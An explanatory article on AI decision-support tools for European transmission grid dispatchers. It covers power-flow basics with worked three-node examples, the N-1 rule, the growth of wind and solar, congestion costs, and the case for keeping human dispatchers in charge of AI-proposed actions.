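# AI decision support for power grid dispatchers as wind and solar power grow to 2030

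## What a transmission dispatcher does and how power flows are managed

A transmission system operator (TSO) runs a high-voltage electricity grid, often for a whole country, as RTE does in France and TenneT in the Netherlands. In the TSO's control room, dispatchers watch the grid around the clock and order changes when there is congestion, meaning that a line or transformer carries more power than its limit, or would after a fault. Wind and solar generation, which depends on the weather, is making congestion harder to predict, and TSOs are starting to give dispatchers artificial intelligence (AI) software that forecasts overloads and proposes remedies. Engineers and researchers disagree about how much of the decision such software should take over in the years to 2030. Their disagreement depends on details of the dispatcher's job and on the physics of power flow.

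### The control room and its tools

Dispatchers monitor the grid through sensors in substations, the sites where lines meet. The sensors report voltages, flows and switch positions to a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which also carries switching commands back. Some readings are missing or wrong, so a program called a state estimator computes the condition of the grid that best fits the available readings. Dispatchers can then test actions on a grid model based on this estimate before ordering them.

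Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, list three conditions that must always hold on a grid. Equipment must not overheat, voltage must stay within about 10% of its nominal value, and production must equal consumption from moment to moment. The grid's frequency (50 hertz in Europe) shows whether production and consumption match. Congestion is an overheating problem, but fixing it can disturb the voltage.

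Machines already do part of this work. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) describes how control centres automated the minute-to-minute adjustment of power plants, the reconnection of lines after brief faults and routine security checks. Dispatchers still do the switching by hand, study the grid before a line goes out for maintenance, and step in when something fails. *Enhanced System Supervision and Control* (Dimeas, Hatziargyriou and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission, finds that in almost all TSO control centres, frequency control is the only function that runs as a closed loop, in which a computer measures and acts with no person in between. The other tools mainly advise dispatchers, and the report requires them to be available at least 99.95% of the time, which allows a little over four hours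 of downtime a year.

Dispatchers spend much of their shift on problems that have not happened yet. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, each TSO must at a minimum analyse the security of its grid a year ahead, a day ahead and within the day. The year-ahead study helps decide which lines can go out of service for maintenance, and when. The day before, planners put forecasts of demand and generation into the grid model, look for overloads and note what might relieve them. Within the day, forecasts come in five-minute steps and reach a few hours ahead, and using them takes a good deal of manual entry and simulation, according to Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. In real time, the TSO must simulate the listed faults at least once every 15 minutes. *Power Grid Congestion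 Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) points out that on a real grid, people foresee most congestion and deal with it in advance. The problems that surprise the dispatcher are mostly those the forecasts missed, plus equipment failures.

*Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) breaks a dispatcher's decision into four steps: notice what is going on, work out what it means, explore possible actions and their consequences, and carry one out. Control rooms have plenty of software for the first two steps, but dispatchers explore actions using a simulator and their own ideas about what to try in it. The new AI tools are mainly meant to help with this third step.

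### How power divides among lines

Power spreads over every available path, and more of it takes the paths that oppose it less, so a dispatcher cannot send it from a chosen plant to a chosen city. Dispatchers also cannot directly adjust the flow on an ordinary line. To change it, they have to change how much power enters or leaves the grid at particular points, or change which lines connect to which.

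Each line has a limit because current heats the metal, and the heat grows with the square of the current. A hot line expands and sags. If it sags far enough, current jumps to the ground or a tree, the line trips, and its power moves at once to the remaining lines, which may then overload. Kelly and colleagues trace the 2003 blackout in North America to a sagging line of this kind. Because heating takes time, a line can usually carry more than its limit for a short while, and dispatchers depend on that delay.

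Engineers calculate flows in two ways. The full calculation, called AC power flow (for alternating current), finds the voltage at every node of the grid, the losses in the lines, and the reactive power, a back-and-forth exchange of energy that does no work but holds voltage up. Its equations are nonlinear, so a computer has to approach the answer in repeated steps, and sometimes it fails to reach one. The simplified calculation goes by the name DC power flow, although the grid it describes still runs on alternating current. It assumes that every voltage sits at its nominal value and ignores losses and reactive power. What remains is one linear rule for each line:

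flow from i to j = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

Here θ is the voltage angle, which measures how far the alternating wave at one node runs ahead of the wave at another, and x is the reactance, the line's opposition to alternating current. A computer can solve thousands of these linear problems in the time it takes to run far fewer full calculations. Kelly and colleagues judged that the simplification loses little accuracy, but they were writing for entrants in a software competition whose simulator controlled voltage automatically, which dispatchers can't rely on. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) lists gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power among the causes of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and a DC calculation includes neither quantity.

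A grid of three nodes is enough to show how the simplified calculation works. Identical lines join A, B and C in a triangle. A plant at A produces 210 megawatts (MW), a plant at B produces 90 MW, and a city at C consumes 300 MW. From A to C there is a direct path of one line and a detour through B of two lines. The detour offers twice the opposition and so takes half as much power: of A's 210 MW, 140 go straight to C and 70 go round by B. In the same way B sends 60 MW directly and 30 MW round by A. On the line between A and B, the two detours run in opposite directions and partly cancel. The totals are:

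- A–C: 140 + 30 = 170 MW
- B–C: 60 + 70 = 130 MW
- A–B: 70 − 30 = 40 MW, flowing from A to B

The linear rule gives the same answer. With every reactance set to 1 and the angle at C set to 0, the balance at A is 2θ_A − θ_B = 210 and the balance at B is 2θ_B − θ_A = 90. The solution is θ_A = 170 and θ_B = 130. The flows are the differences between the angles.

Now suppose that A–C can carry 220 MW, B–C can carry only 120 MW, and A–B has spare capacity. B–C is then 10 MW over its limit.

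One remedy is redispatch, in which the dispatcher orders the plant at B to produce less and the plant at A to produce more. Each megawatt shifted from B to A takes two thirds of a megawatt off line B–C, but a third of A's added output flows through B onto the same line, so the net relief is only a third of a megawatt. Removing a 10 MW overload therefore requires shifting 30 MW. If the plant at A costs €20 more per megawatt-hour than the plant at B, redispatch costs €600 for each hour the overload lasts. If the plant at B is a wind farm, ordering it to produce less is called curtailment, and the energy it could have generated is lost.

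The other remedy is a topological action, which means changing the grid's connections. If the dispatcher opens line A–B, power from each plant can flow only along its direct line to C. Line A–C then carries A's 210 MW and line B–C carries B's 90 MW, both within their limits. Neither plant has to change its output, so the action adds no fuel cost.

Dispatchers can also regroup connections inside a substation. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) describes the usual model, in which a substation has two busbars, thick conductors to which lines, generators and customers attach. Power flows freely between things on the same busbar, but not between the two busbars when the switch connecting them is open. Moving a line from one busbar to the other then splits one node of the grid into two, which changes the routes power takes. These actions, together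 with redispatch and disconnecting customers, are most of a dispatcher's remedies for overloads. Kelly and colleagues rank them by cost. Switching a line and splitting or coupling busbars are the cheapest, redispatch is more expensive, and disconnecting customers is the last resort.

### The N-1 rule

Opening A–B is a good choice only as long as no other line fails. Dispatchers have to keep flows within limits now and also make sure that losing any single element, whether a line, a transformer or a power plant, would leave the rest within limits. This is called the N-1 rule, because N stands for all the elements in service and the grid has to cope with one fewer.

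| Situation | A–C (limit 220 MW) | B–C (limit 120 MW) | A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 170 | **130** | 40 |
| 30 MW moved from B to A | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| A–B opened | 210 | 90 | open |
| A–C fails, A–B closed | lost | **300** | 210 |
| A–C fails, A–B open | lost | at most 90 | open; A cut off |

If A–C fails while A–B is closed, all the city's power has to pass through B–C, which would carry two and a half times its limit. If A–B is already open, B–C is safe, but the failure cuts off the plant at A and leaves the city 210 MW short. Opening A–B costs nothing, but it removes a path that the grid would need after a fault.

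Redispatch also fails the N-1 rule here, although it keeps the path in service. If A–C is lost, all the power for C must arrive over a line that can carry only 120 MW, whichever plant produces it. Demand at C is 300 MW, so this grid breaks the rule in every configuration. A real TSO would have to build another line, find production at C, or accept that a fault means disconnecting customers. Real grids have many more paths, so there are usually better options, but a switching action that clears an existing overload still needs its own fault check before anyone orders it.

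Under European law, a grid is in its normal state if it would stay within limits after any fault on the TSO's list once the available remedial actions have taken effect. If those actions would not be enough, the grid is in the alert state, even though all flows are still within limits. Once a limit is exceeded, the grid is in the emergency state. A TSO does not have to meet the N-1 rule during a switching sequence or while it prepares and activates a remedial action. It is also exempt where the consequences would stay local, unless its government decides otherwise.

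Dispatchers therefore have two ways to satisfy the rule. They can take preventive action before a fault, arranging the flows so that the fault would do no harm. Or they can prepare a curative action and carry it out only if the fault happens, in the short time during which the remaining lines can bear the overload. Curative actions are attractive because most feared faults never happen, and an action that is never carried out costs nothing. But they have to be fast, and while switching is quick, starting a power plant can take hours, so redispatch often has to be preventive. For the same reason, the European Commission tells TSOs to act as close to real time as the activation time of the remedy and the urgency of the case permit. It also tells them to weigh the chance that switching itself causes a failure or a short circuit.

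Marot and Rozier's team at RTE describe a scenario in which these timings conflict. At 7:00 a dispatcher is watching two areas. According to the forecast, a fault in the first area around 9:00 would overload some lines, and simulations have found three actions that would correct it. A fault in the second area around 8:30 would also cause trouble, but only preventive action would work there, and the dispatcher has a couple of minutes left to start it. The second area is more urgent, but its forecast may be wrong. The dispatcher is better off waiting on the first area, since a new simulation at 8:00 may show that the problem has gone. The action in one area may also weaken the other, or conflict with maintenance work that the model does not yet include. Marot and colleagues call this a simple case and offer no solution.

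### Why dispatchers search by experience

The three-node grid has only one line worth opening, but a real grid has too many possible switching actions for anyone to check them all. At a substation with two busbars and six connections, each connection can go on either busbar, which gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. Half are mirror images of the other half, so 32 differ electrically. Some of these can be ruled out because they would isolate a plant or a customer, but the number of combinations multiplies with each additional substation. Before any are ruled out, seven substations of this size have 32⁷ joint arrangements, about 34 billion.

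*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) uses a standard test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, far smaller than any national grid. This grid has 405 possible switching actions, or 203 if mirror images are counted once. Even with the lower count, there are more than eight million possible sequences of three actions.

Viebahn and colleagues studied part of TenneT's 110-kilovolt grid in the north of the Netherlands, where solar parks were expected to cause large overloads and there was little scope for redispatch. They allowed changes at only seven substations. Changing one substation gave about 200 valid configurations, changing two gave about 15,000, and changing three gave about 600,000. At one second per flow calculation, checking all the two-substation configurations would take about four hours, and checking all the three-substation ones about a week. Those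 times cover a single moment and exclude the N-1 check, which would repeat the calculation for every fault on the list. Faster computers help, but each additional substation multiplies the work. The dispatcher could not check only the single-substation changes, because none of them removed the overloads, while some combinations of two or three did.

Dispatchers cannot test every possible switching pattern, so they recall those that helped in similar situations, try a few in the simulator and use one that works. This reliance on experience makes their skill local. According to the RTE paper, a dispatcher who moves to a different part of the grid can need months of study to learn it. The method is sensible, but it can miss good actions that nobody has tried before. Kelly and colleagues add that experience served well while the grid was static and its behaviour predictable.

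Switching is a cheap way to relieve congestion, and the idea dates from the 1980s, but *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) still describes its use by TSOs as minimal because the right configuration is so hard to find. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (September 2026) reports that TSOs are increasingly using software to look for it, and warns that splitting busbars makes the grid considerably more complex to operate. These descriptions can both be true, since the practice is starting from almost nothing. Much of the AI research for control rooms concerns switching because the possible savings are large and a person with a simulator cannot find most of them.

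### Three ways to share a decision

If software can search where people cannot, someone has to decide how to use its findings. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers and staff from transmission system operators and railways, distinguishes three arrangements for making that decision.

**Advisory software** gathers information, identifies the problem and may rank some remedies, but a person chooses and carries out the action. In the three-node grid, it would list the 30 MW redispatch and the option of opening line A–B, with the cost of each and its effect if A–C failed. The dispatcher would choose one or neither. GridOptions, a tool used in TenneT's control room, works only in this way. It offers several plans for managing congestion over the next 24 hours and lists the advantages and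 drawbacks of each.

**Person and machine refine a plan together.** The dispatcher might reject the opening of A–B, ask for a smaller redispatch combined with other switching, and get a new calculation. Information flows both ways, and each side can learn from the other's choices. The framework's definition also covers cases in which both act independently on the same task, provided each keeps track of what the other is doing.

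**Software acts under supervision.** It carries out well-defined tasks by itself, such as keeping one group of lines within limits, while the dispatcher decides which tasks to hand over and takes back control when something breaks. This is automatic control because no person approves each action. Programs that learn by trial and error in a simulator are the main candidates for it.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not think one arrangement suits every situation. They want GridOptions to develop gradually, with more advanced arrangements introduced only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. Supporters of faster automation can argue that requiring a person to approve every action limits how many actions the grid can use and how quickly it can use them.

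Disagreements about facts underlie this. All the advice comes from a model, and if the model has a switch in the wrong position or leaves out voltage, the plan it ranks best may work poorly on the real grid. A dispatcher's approval protects against that only if the dispatcher notices the error. The RTE researchers want people to stay in charge, but they fear that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely on the software and slowly lose the knowledge they would need to correct it. The time available also matters, since a forecast overload six hours away leaves room for discussion, while an overload after a fault may leave minutes, and some disturbances are over before anyone has read the alarm. EU law makes the TSO responsible for dealing with violations of the grid's limits, but it does not settle how much blame belongs to a dispatcher who approved, in two minutes, a plan that would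 take a week to check against the alternatives.

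## Why more wind and solar power make flow management harder

How often dispatchers face such decisions depends partly on how much power comes from wind and solar. Renewable sources, including hydropower and biomass, supplied 47.3% of the EU's net electricity generation in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *EU nears halfway point for renewable electricity in 2025* (2026). That share hardly changed from 2024, but solar output rose by 24.6% while hydropower fell by 11.8%. Wind and solar made up 65% of the renewable total, or about 31% of all generation.

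The share will have to grow much faster to meet the 2030 goals. The member states' own plans add up to 66% of electricity generation, according to *EU national targets show gas in decline*, an analysis by the energy think tank Ember. REPowerEU, the EU's programme for moving away from Russian fuel, aims for 72%.

Renewables supply a much smaller share of all energy than of electricity, because most vehicles, boilers and factories still burn fuel. The European Environment Agency (EEA) estimates that renewables covered 26.3% of the EU's final energy consumption in 2025, against a binding target of 42.5% for 2030. The target matters to dispatchers because the electric cars and heat pumps that help to meet it add demand to the grid.

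National figures differ widely:

- **Germany** got 55.1% of its gross electricity consumption from renewables in 2025 and has a target of 80% for 2030, as UBA's *Share of renewable energies in gross electricity consumption* (2026) shows. UBA is the country's environment agency. The share of all energy was 23.8%, with 41% planned for 2030, according to UBA's *Anteil erneuerbarer Energien am Bruttoendenergieverbrauch* (2026).
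- **The Netherlands** got 49% of its electricity production from renewables in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Netherlands hits record electricity production and exports in 2025* (2026). The country produced 132 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours each). Wind and solar plants supplied about 58 TWh of that, by the figures in CBS's *Renewable electricity; production and capacity*, from the national statistics office. Renewables covered 22.7% of all energy, according to CBS's *23 percent of energy consumption comes from renewable sources*.
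- **France** got about 27% of its electricity generation from renewables in 2025, going by the totals in RTE's *BE 2025*, the TSO's annual review. Nuclear plants produced 68%. RTE's planning looks to 2035, when France would need at least 270 TWh of renewable electricity a year, according to RTE's *R&D Strategic Roadmap 2025-2028*. In 2025 it had 148 TWh.

### What changes on the grid

Wind farms and solar parks are built where there is wind, sun and space, often far from the cities and factories that use the power. In *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026), the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's energy regulator, reports that renewable capacity keeps growing in regions with little demand, and that strong flows between the main areas of generation and consumption strain the connecting lines.

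Flows can also reverse within hours. In the three-node grid, the flow on line A–B is one third of the difference between the two plants' outputs. With 210 MW at A and 90 MW at B, 40 MW runs from A to B. Suppose the plant at A is a solar park. By evening its output has dropped to 60 MW, and the plant at B has increased its output to 240 MW to fill the gap. Now 60 MW runs from B to A, and line B–C carries 180 MW instead of 130 MW.

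Prices can make these swings more abrupt. When plants offer more power than buyers want, the market price may drop below zero. RTE's *Bilan prévisionnel 2025-2035* (2026), the TSO's long-term outlook, counts 513 hours of negative prices in France in 2025, 576 in Germany and 556 in Spain. About 15 gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts each) of French wind and solar plants have contracts that reward owners for stopping when the price is negative. Many therefore stop and restart together, which changes the balance between production and consumption very quickly. French lawmakers and regulators have recently changed the rules to smooth these stops and restarts.

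Neighbouring plants also have similar weather, so their forecast errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose 100 solar parks each miss their forecast by about 1 MW. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel and the total is typically wrong by about 10 MW. But if a bank of fog over all the parks causes the errors, they add up to about 100 MW. On a larger scale, RTE notes that the midday solar peak creates surpluses in several European countries at once, so when one country has too much power, its neighbours may too.

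Much of the new generation is also hard for a TSO to see. Most new plants in France connect to the lower-voltage distribution grids that serve towns and villages, according to *Power Systems, Flexibility and AI* (Jacquemart, 2026), a presentation by RTE's director for the transformation of system operation. The Netherlands had about 3.2 million solar installations in 2024, by CBS's count. A rooftop panel normally sends no reading to the TSO's control room. The dispatcher sees only that the neighbourhood draws less power from its substation, so when a cloud passes over, demand there seems to jump.

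Distribution companies curtail plants too. In Germany, congestion in their grids caused 35% of all renewable curtailment in 2025, up from 26% in 2024. In the sunny second quarter, the share was 49%, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Redispatching with renewables in the second quarter of 2025* (2025). Market participants that must balance their own purchases and sales, not the distribution companies, arrange the replacement power, so the TSO doesn't choose where it enters the grid.

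Dispatchers also have fewer conventional plants to work with. *Congestion management in the day-ahead timeframe* (Dubbeling and Tindemans, 2025) reports a growing shortage in the Netherlands of plants that can raise their output for redispatch, because many gas and coal plants are too expensive to run on windy or sunny days and are switched off. Since 2022, Dutch grid companies have been able to sign contracts that pay plants to limit their output before the day-ahead market closes, and they now use these contracts widely. Germany pays for a reserve of power plants instead.

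Large power plants also support the grid's voltage. RTE has traditionally regulated voltage at these plants on the transmission grid, and substation equipment extends that regulation to the lower voltage levels. Wind and solar plants connected at those lower levels disrupt this arrangement. They also feed power into the grid through power electronics, which do not by themselves steady it as the heavy spinning generators of conventional plants do. As a result, it is getting harder to relieve an overload without disturbing the voltage.

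New lines would help carry power over long distances, but they take longer to build than wind and solar plants. Germany added almost 10 GW of solar capacity in 2025. Agora Energiewende (2026), a German think tank, expects some of the country's grid bottlenecks to disappear within two to three years, but many to last until well after 2030. Construction also temporarily weakens the grid, because lines must be out of service while crews work on them. RTE plans to invest about €100 billion in its network between 2025 and 2040 and expects those outages to complicate operation.

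### Variability, forecast uncertainty and modelling uncertainty

Three different problems can look alike in a control room.

**Variability** is change that people know about in advance. For example, solar output falls every evening, so a dispatcher can schedule flexible plants to take over. In its *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026), the Belgian TSO Elia analyses variability separately by first examining the season as if every forecast were perfect and then looking at deviations from the forecast.

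**Forecast uncertainty** is the part of the change in wind and solar output that nobody knows yet. RTE has usable wind and solar forecasts up to three days ahead. Jacquemart's figures for 2024 show significant errors in wind forecasts more than three to six hours ahead and in solar forecasts more than six hours ahead, but the forecasts improve rapidly closer to real time. People's decisions add to the uncertainty. A forecast may be right about the sunshine but wrong about the output because the owner switched the plant off when the price turned negative. Jacquemart wants forecasting tools to take more account of such events.

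**Modelling uncertainty** arises because the grid model, its data or its simplifications differ from the real grid. In the earlier example, the plants produce 210 MW at A and 90 MW at B. Even if both figures are exactly right, a model that shows line A–B as closed when it is really open puts 130 MW on line B–C, which has a limit of 120 MW. The real flow is 90 MW, so the dispatcher might pay for redispatch to fix an overload that does not exist. RTE warns of this kind of mistake, in which staff misjudge the state of the grid and activate services they don't need.

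Waiting helps with only one of the three. A forecast for 18:00 is more accurate at 15:00 than in the morning, but a wrong switch position stays wrong until somebody corrects it.

### From a forecast error to an overloaded line

A small change to the three-node grid shows how a weather forecast can lead to an overload. Put a wind farm at A and another at B, each with a forecast of 90 MW. The city at C still needs 300 MW, and a gas plant at C supplies the remaining 120 MW. The gas plant also adjusts whenever the wind farms miss their forecast. Power divides between the direct line and the detour as before, so the rule for line B–C is:

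flow on B–C = ⅔ × output at B + ⅓ × output at A

The forecast flow is 60 + 30 = 90 MW, which leaves 30 MW to spare.

| Actual output | A–C (limit 220 MW) | B–C (limit 120 MW) | A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW at A, 90 MW at B (as forecast) | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 90 MW at A, 120 MW at B | 100 | 110 | 10, from B to A |
| 120 MW at A, 60 MW at B | 100 | 80 | 20, from A to B |
| 120 MW at A, 120 MW at B | 120 | 120 | 0 |

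If the farm at B alone produces 30 MW more than forecast, the flow on line B–C rises by 20 MW. If both farms do, it rises by 30 MW, which uses up the line's margin. Any larger error at both farms overloads the line, although the forecast showed it only three quarters full.

The same rule shows why correlation between forecast errors matters. Suppose each farm's forecast error has a standard deviation of 30 MW, a measure of its typical size. The farm at B then contributes an error of 20 MW to line B–C, and the farm at A contributes 10 MW. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(20² + 10²), or about 22 MW. If they always move together, they add up to 30 MW. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the 120 MW limit rises from about 9% to about 16%.

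On line A–B, by contrast, identical errors at the two farms cancel completely. Shared weather makes flows between neighbouring wind farms easier to predict but flows out of their region harder, and long distances already strain the lines that carry power out of the region.

The change in flow on a line also depends on which plant compensates. If a plant at A, rather than C, reduces its output to offset an extra 30 MW at B, the flow on line B–C rises by only 10 MW. A forecast of a country's total wind power is therefore of little use for predicting the flow on any one line. Dispatchers need to know where the forecast error is and which plants will offset it.

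### What congestion costs

Germany publishes the most detailed figures. In 2025 its grid companies took congestion measures totalling 30.3 TWh, almost the same as in 2024. The total includes both reductions and increases in power plant output, as well as countertrading, in which TSOs trade electricity across a border to reduce a flow. Renewable plants lost 9.4 TWh of output, or 3.5% of all renewable generation.

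The overall figure was stable, but curtailment of solar plants rose by 94%, to 2.7 TWh, after a year of rapid construction and an unusually sunny spring and summer. Curtailment of offshore wind farms fell by 27%, to 3.4 TWh. Bottlenecks also limited conventional plants, whose output grid companies reduced by 6.2 TWh, 21% more than in 2024.

The costs came to €3.08 billion. The German government broke them down in written answers to members of parliament, the Bundestag's *Redispatch-Vorbehalt und Netzentwicklungsplan 2025* (2026):

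| Cost in € million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to owners of curtailed renewable plants | 554 | 435 |
| Redispatch of conventional plants in the market | 1,233 | 1,178 |
| Keeping reserve plants ready | 696 | 955 |
| Running reserve plants | 372 | 412 |
| Countertrading | 98 | 96 |
| Total | 2,954 | 3,076 |

The total bill is a poor measure of how hard the grid was to run. It rose by only €122 million from 2024, although keeping the reserve ready cost €259 million more. Reserve costs rose because the reserve gained another power plant, plant owners stocked up on fuel, and several older plants needed upgrades. Compensation for curtailed plants fell because higher market prices reduced the subsidy their owners lost.

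Congestion costs are far lower in France, but RTE expects them to reach about €450 million a year by 2035, four to five times the current level. French wind and solar plant owners also cut their output by about 3 TWh in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. They did so because prices were negative, and would have done so even with unlimited transmission capacity.

New demand could ease or worsen congestion, depending on where it connects. A data centre next to a wind farm uses power that the grid would otherwise have to carry elsewhere, while one on the far side of a bottleneck increases the flow through it. By late November 2025, RTE had granted about 30 GW of grid access to new customers, including 14 GW for data centres, and about half of the total was due to start up between 2025 and 2029. Little of this demand has arrived so far. French consumption stayed flat in 2025, about 6% below its 2014–2019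 average, which leaves more surplus power to manage.

*Prognose des Umfangs und der Kosten der Maßnahmen für Engpassmanagement* (2026), a forecast by the four German TSOs published through the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts the cost of congestion management at €4.58 billion in 2027 and €4.87 billion a year from 2029 to 2031. These numbers deserve little weight because the TSOs modelled only two twelve-month periods, the later one ending in March 2029, and used the same result for 2029, 2030 and 2031. They also took their scenarios from a worst-case study of how much reserve capacity the country needs, which tends to push the estimate up.

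Modelling uncertainty has the opposite effect. The calculation uses data for the whole year in advance and always selects the cheapest suitable plant, which no dispatcher can do. It also only partly includes forecast errors and plant failures. The members of parliament cite a study commissioned by Amprion, one of the four TSOs, as predicting a clear fall in costs. The government replies that a reliable forecast is hardly possible, because so much depends on new lines, demand and the weather.

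### Why congestion can fall while renewables grow

German congestion volumes do not simply follow the renewable share. They rose from 20.2 TWh in 2019 to 34.3 TWh in 2023, then fell to 30.3 TWh in 2024, according to Statista's *Entwicklung des Volumens für das Netzengpassmanagement im deutschen Stromnetz* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026, volumes were 9% lower and costs 11% lower than a year earlier, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026).

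The best evidence that grid expansion reduces curtailment comes from the same quarter. Offshore wind farms generated 9.7 TWh, up from 6.7 TWh, yet their curtailment fell by 25%, partly because of new lines, according to the regulator. But curtailment of onshore wind rose by 39% after more wind and more construction, and onshore wind is still growing in places that lack new lines.

The mix of wind and solar plants in an area also affects how much redispatch is needed. Agora Energiewende finds that a moderate number of new solar plants in an area dominated by wind, or of new wind turbines in an area dominated by solar, adds little redispatch. Strong wind and strong sun seldom coincide, so wind and solar plants can share a power line.

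Forecasts are improving too. Jacquemart reports important recent progress in predicting local renewable generation, which matters most for individual lines. RTE can also adjust more plants. The wind and solar capacity taking part in its real-time balancing grew almost tenfold in 2025, to 5.6 GW.

Batteries can store midday power that would otherwise overload a line. In Germany, any storage unit above 100 kilowatts must take part in redispatch unless it is selling balancing services. But owners normally charge their batteries when power is cheap and discharge them when it is expensive, and Germany has a single wholesale price that doesn't reflect local congestion. A battery can therefore relieve a line one day and add to its load the next. According to the government, the grid companies are still working out how to use storage more in redispatch.

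Dynamic line rating lets existing lines carry more power by adjusting their limits to the weather. A TSO normally sets a line's limit by assuming unfavourable weather, but wind cools the line, so it can safely carry more on windy days, which is often when wind farms produce most. However, the limit then varies with the weather along the whole route, so the dispatcher has to rely on forecasts of both the limit and the flow.

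### What this does to the dispatcher's workload

Redispatch volume in terawatt-hours does not show how busy a control room is, because one large order can move as much energy as fifty small ones. The number of days with redispatch is a slightly better measure. The Austrian TSO APG needed redispatch on 25 days in June 2026, up from 13 in June 2025, but its redispatch costs for the first half of the year fell from €43.5 million in 2025 to €37.0 million in 2026. This suggests that costs can fall even as intervention becomes more frequent, although one month in one country is weak evidence of a trend.

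The difficult hours have also spread across the year. RTE used to worry mostly about cold winter evenings, when demand peaks. It now also watches for hours when demand is low and renewable output is high, and Jacquemart considers sunny spring afternoons as tough to manage as winter evening peaks. Dispatchers also have more people to coordinate with, because the plants, batteries and flexible customers that could take part in a remedy are growing from hundreds to millions, and many connect to grids that companies other than the TSO run.

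These decisions depend on one another more than before. RTE may need the same battery or power plant to relieve a line and to balance supply and demand nationwide, and once a dispatcher has used it for one purpose, it may not be available for the other. RTE is also installing more local automatic devices, which can work against each other or against the dispatcher's plan. Cheap remedies often need long notice, so a dispatcher who waits for a better forecast can lose the chance to use them.

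Dispatchers' experience helps less when the pattern of flows changes. During the sunny summer of 2025, German congestion shifted towards flows between east and west. Turning down offshore wind farms has little effect on those flows and countertrading has none, so remedies that had worked on the usual flows would have given dispatchers little relief. French nuclear plants used to reduce output mostly at night and at weekends, but in spring and summer they now often do so around midday to make room for solar power. RTE concludes that its control-room staff will find it increasingly difficult to rely on past experience and learning on the job alone.

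When dispatchers can't predict how the grid will behave, they keep larger safety margins, which cost money because they leave usable capacity idle. RTE estimates that tools that allow smaller margins could cut congestion volumes by 5% to 10% and save €20–50 million a year. It also expects the new tools to be more complex than the ones its staff know, and warns that dispatchers who misinterpret them could run the grid less well than before.

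## The case for dispatchers who decide with proposals from AI

RTE and TenneT both want better tools for their dispatchers, though RTE fears that dispatchers may misread them. Researchers at both TSOs think software should search for remedies and dispatchers should choose among them. GridOptions is the first such tool in a TenneT control room, and the European research project AI4REALNET is developing others.

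### Why RTE wants people to stay in charge

Marot and colleagues at RTE argued in 2020 that dispatchers should make the decisions, with AI proposing actions. They rejected a fully autonomous grid for a system this large and critical, though they understood its appeal as the work became more complex. Running the grid requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, and they believed only people could reasonably provide these.

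*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on observation at TenneT, reports that dispatchers coordinate even routine switching with substation staff, because switching is loud and can endanger people working nearby. To reduce a power plant's output, dispatchers normally contact the owner and wait for a reply. They can order the reduction only in an emergency. They also check what their tools report against other sources before acting, because they bear the responsibility.

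Responsibility and accountability are the strongest part of the 2020 argument, because better software does not change who has to answer for a blackout. The points about coordination and explanation may weaken as software improves, because they depend partly on what it can do.

The RTE team criticized existing control rooms just as strongly. TSOs had met new needs by adding applications and screens, and left dispatchers to work out which information mattered. The team judged that this "supervise everything" approach was manageable with up to about ten applications. Beyond that it fails, because people can mainly concentrate on one task at a time and hold only a few pieces of information in mind. The team expected data volumes to grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In the TenneT control room that Koster visited, each dispatcher had six displays and shared a wall of screens.

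Existing tools also searched for remedies one moment at a time. A switching action might work at 9:00 but cause trouble at noon, and the dispatcher had to foresee that alone. Marot and colleagues hoped that better support would let dispatchers use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility, meaning its adjustable plants, batteries and connections. They hoped operating costs would then rise by a few percent instead of doubling, but they had not measured either effect.

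An incident Koster observed supports both parts of the argument. A line's loading rose to 110%, although the forecast showed no congestion there. The dispatcher waited at first and looked for a backup plan. When alarms went off at 120%, the dispatcher tested two ways to reroute the power, but neither relieved the line enough, and redispatch would have taken too long. So the dispatcher isolated part of the grid, which cleared the overload but left that part without N-1 security. The dispatcher then ordered redispatch from two producers to deal with a 50 MW surplus, while searching several systems for the cause, and found that a plant that had declared zero output was producing 70 MW.

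No tool had proposed the isolation, and a person had to judge that the temporary risk was acceptable. But software can easily compare a plant's declared output with its measured output, which the dispatcher had to do by hand during an incident. Koster's visit covered only two half-shifts, so the case provides little evidence of how common such incidents are.

### From alarms to tasks

Marot and colleagues proposed replacing this arrangement with hypervision, a control-room interface organised around tasks and recommended actions instead of separate screens and alarms. The applications keep running in the background, and software combines their output into a list of tasks. Each task includes the problem, its priority, the time left to solve it, the likely cause, related events, the people involved, and possible actions with their expected effects. The system stores the dispatcher's decision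 with the task so that people and software can learn from it.

In RTE's 7:00 scenario, Hypervision would show the dispatcher two tasks, with the more urgent one, in the second area, at the top. The dispatcher would still have to decide whether to trust the forecast for that area, but would not have to work out from several screens which problem was more urgent.

Ideally, most tasks would come from forecasts rather than live alarms, so dispatchers could prepare for them. Dispatchers could also add tasks, change their order, put one aside and return to it, or pass it to a colleague with a lighter workload. The RTE team wanted people to be able to edit the list because automatic ranking can introduce a bias. Editing is only a partial safeguard, because a dispatcher can move a task up the list but will have trouble noticing a problem for which the software never created a task.

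### An assistant that dispatchers can correct

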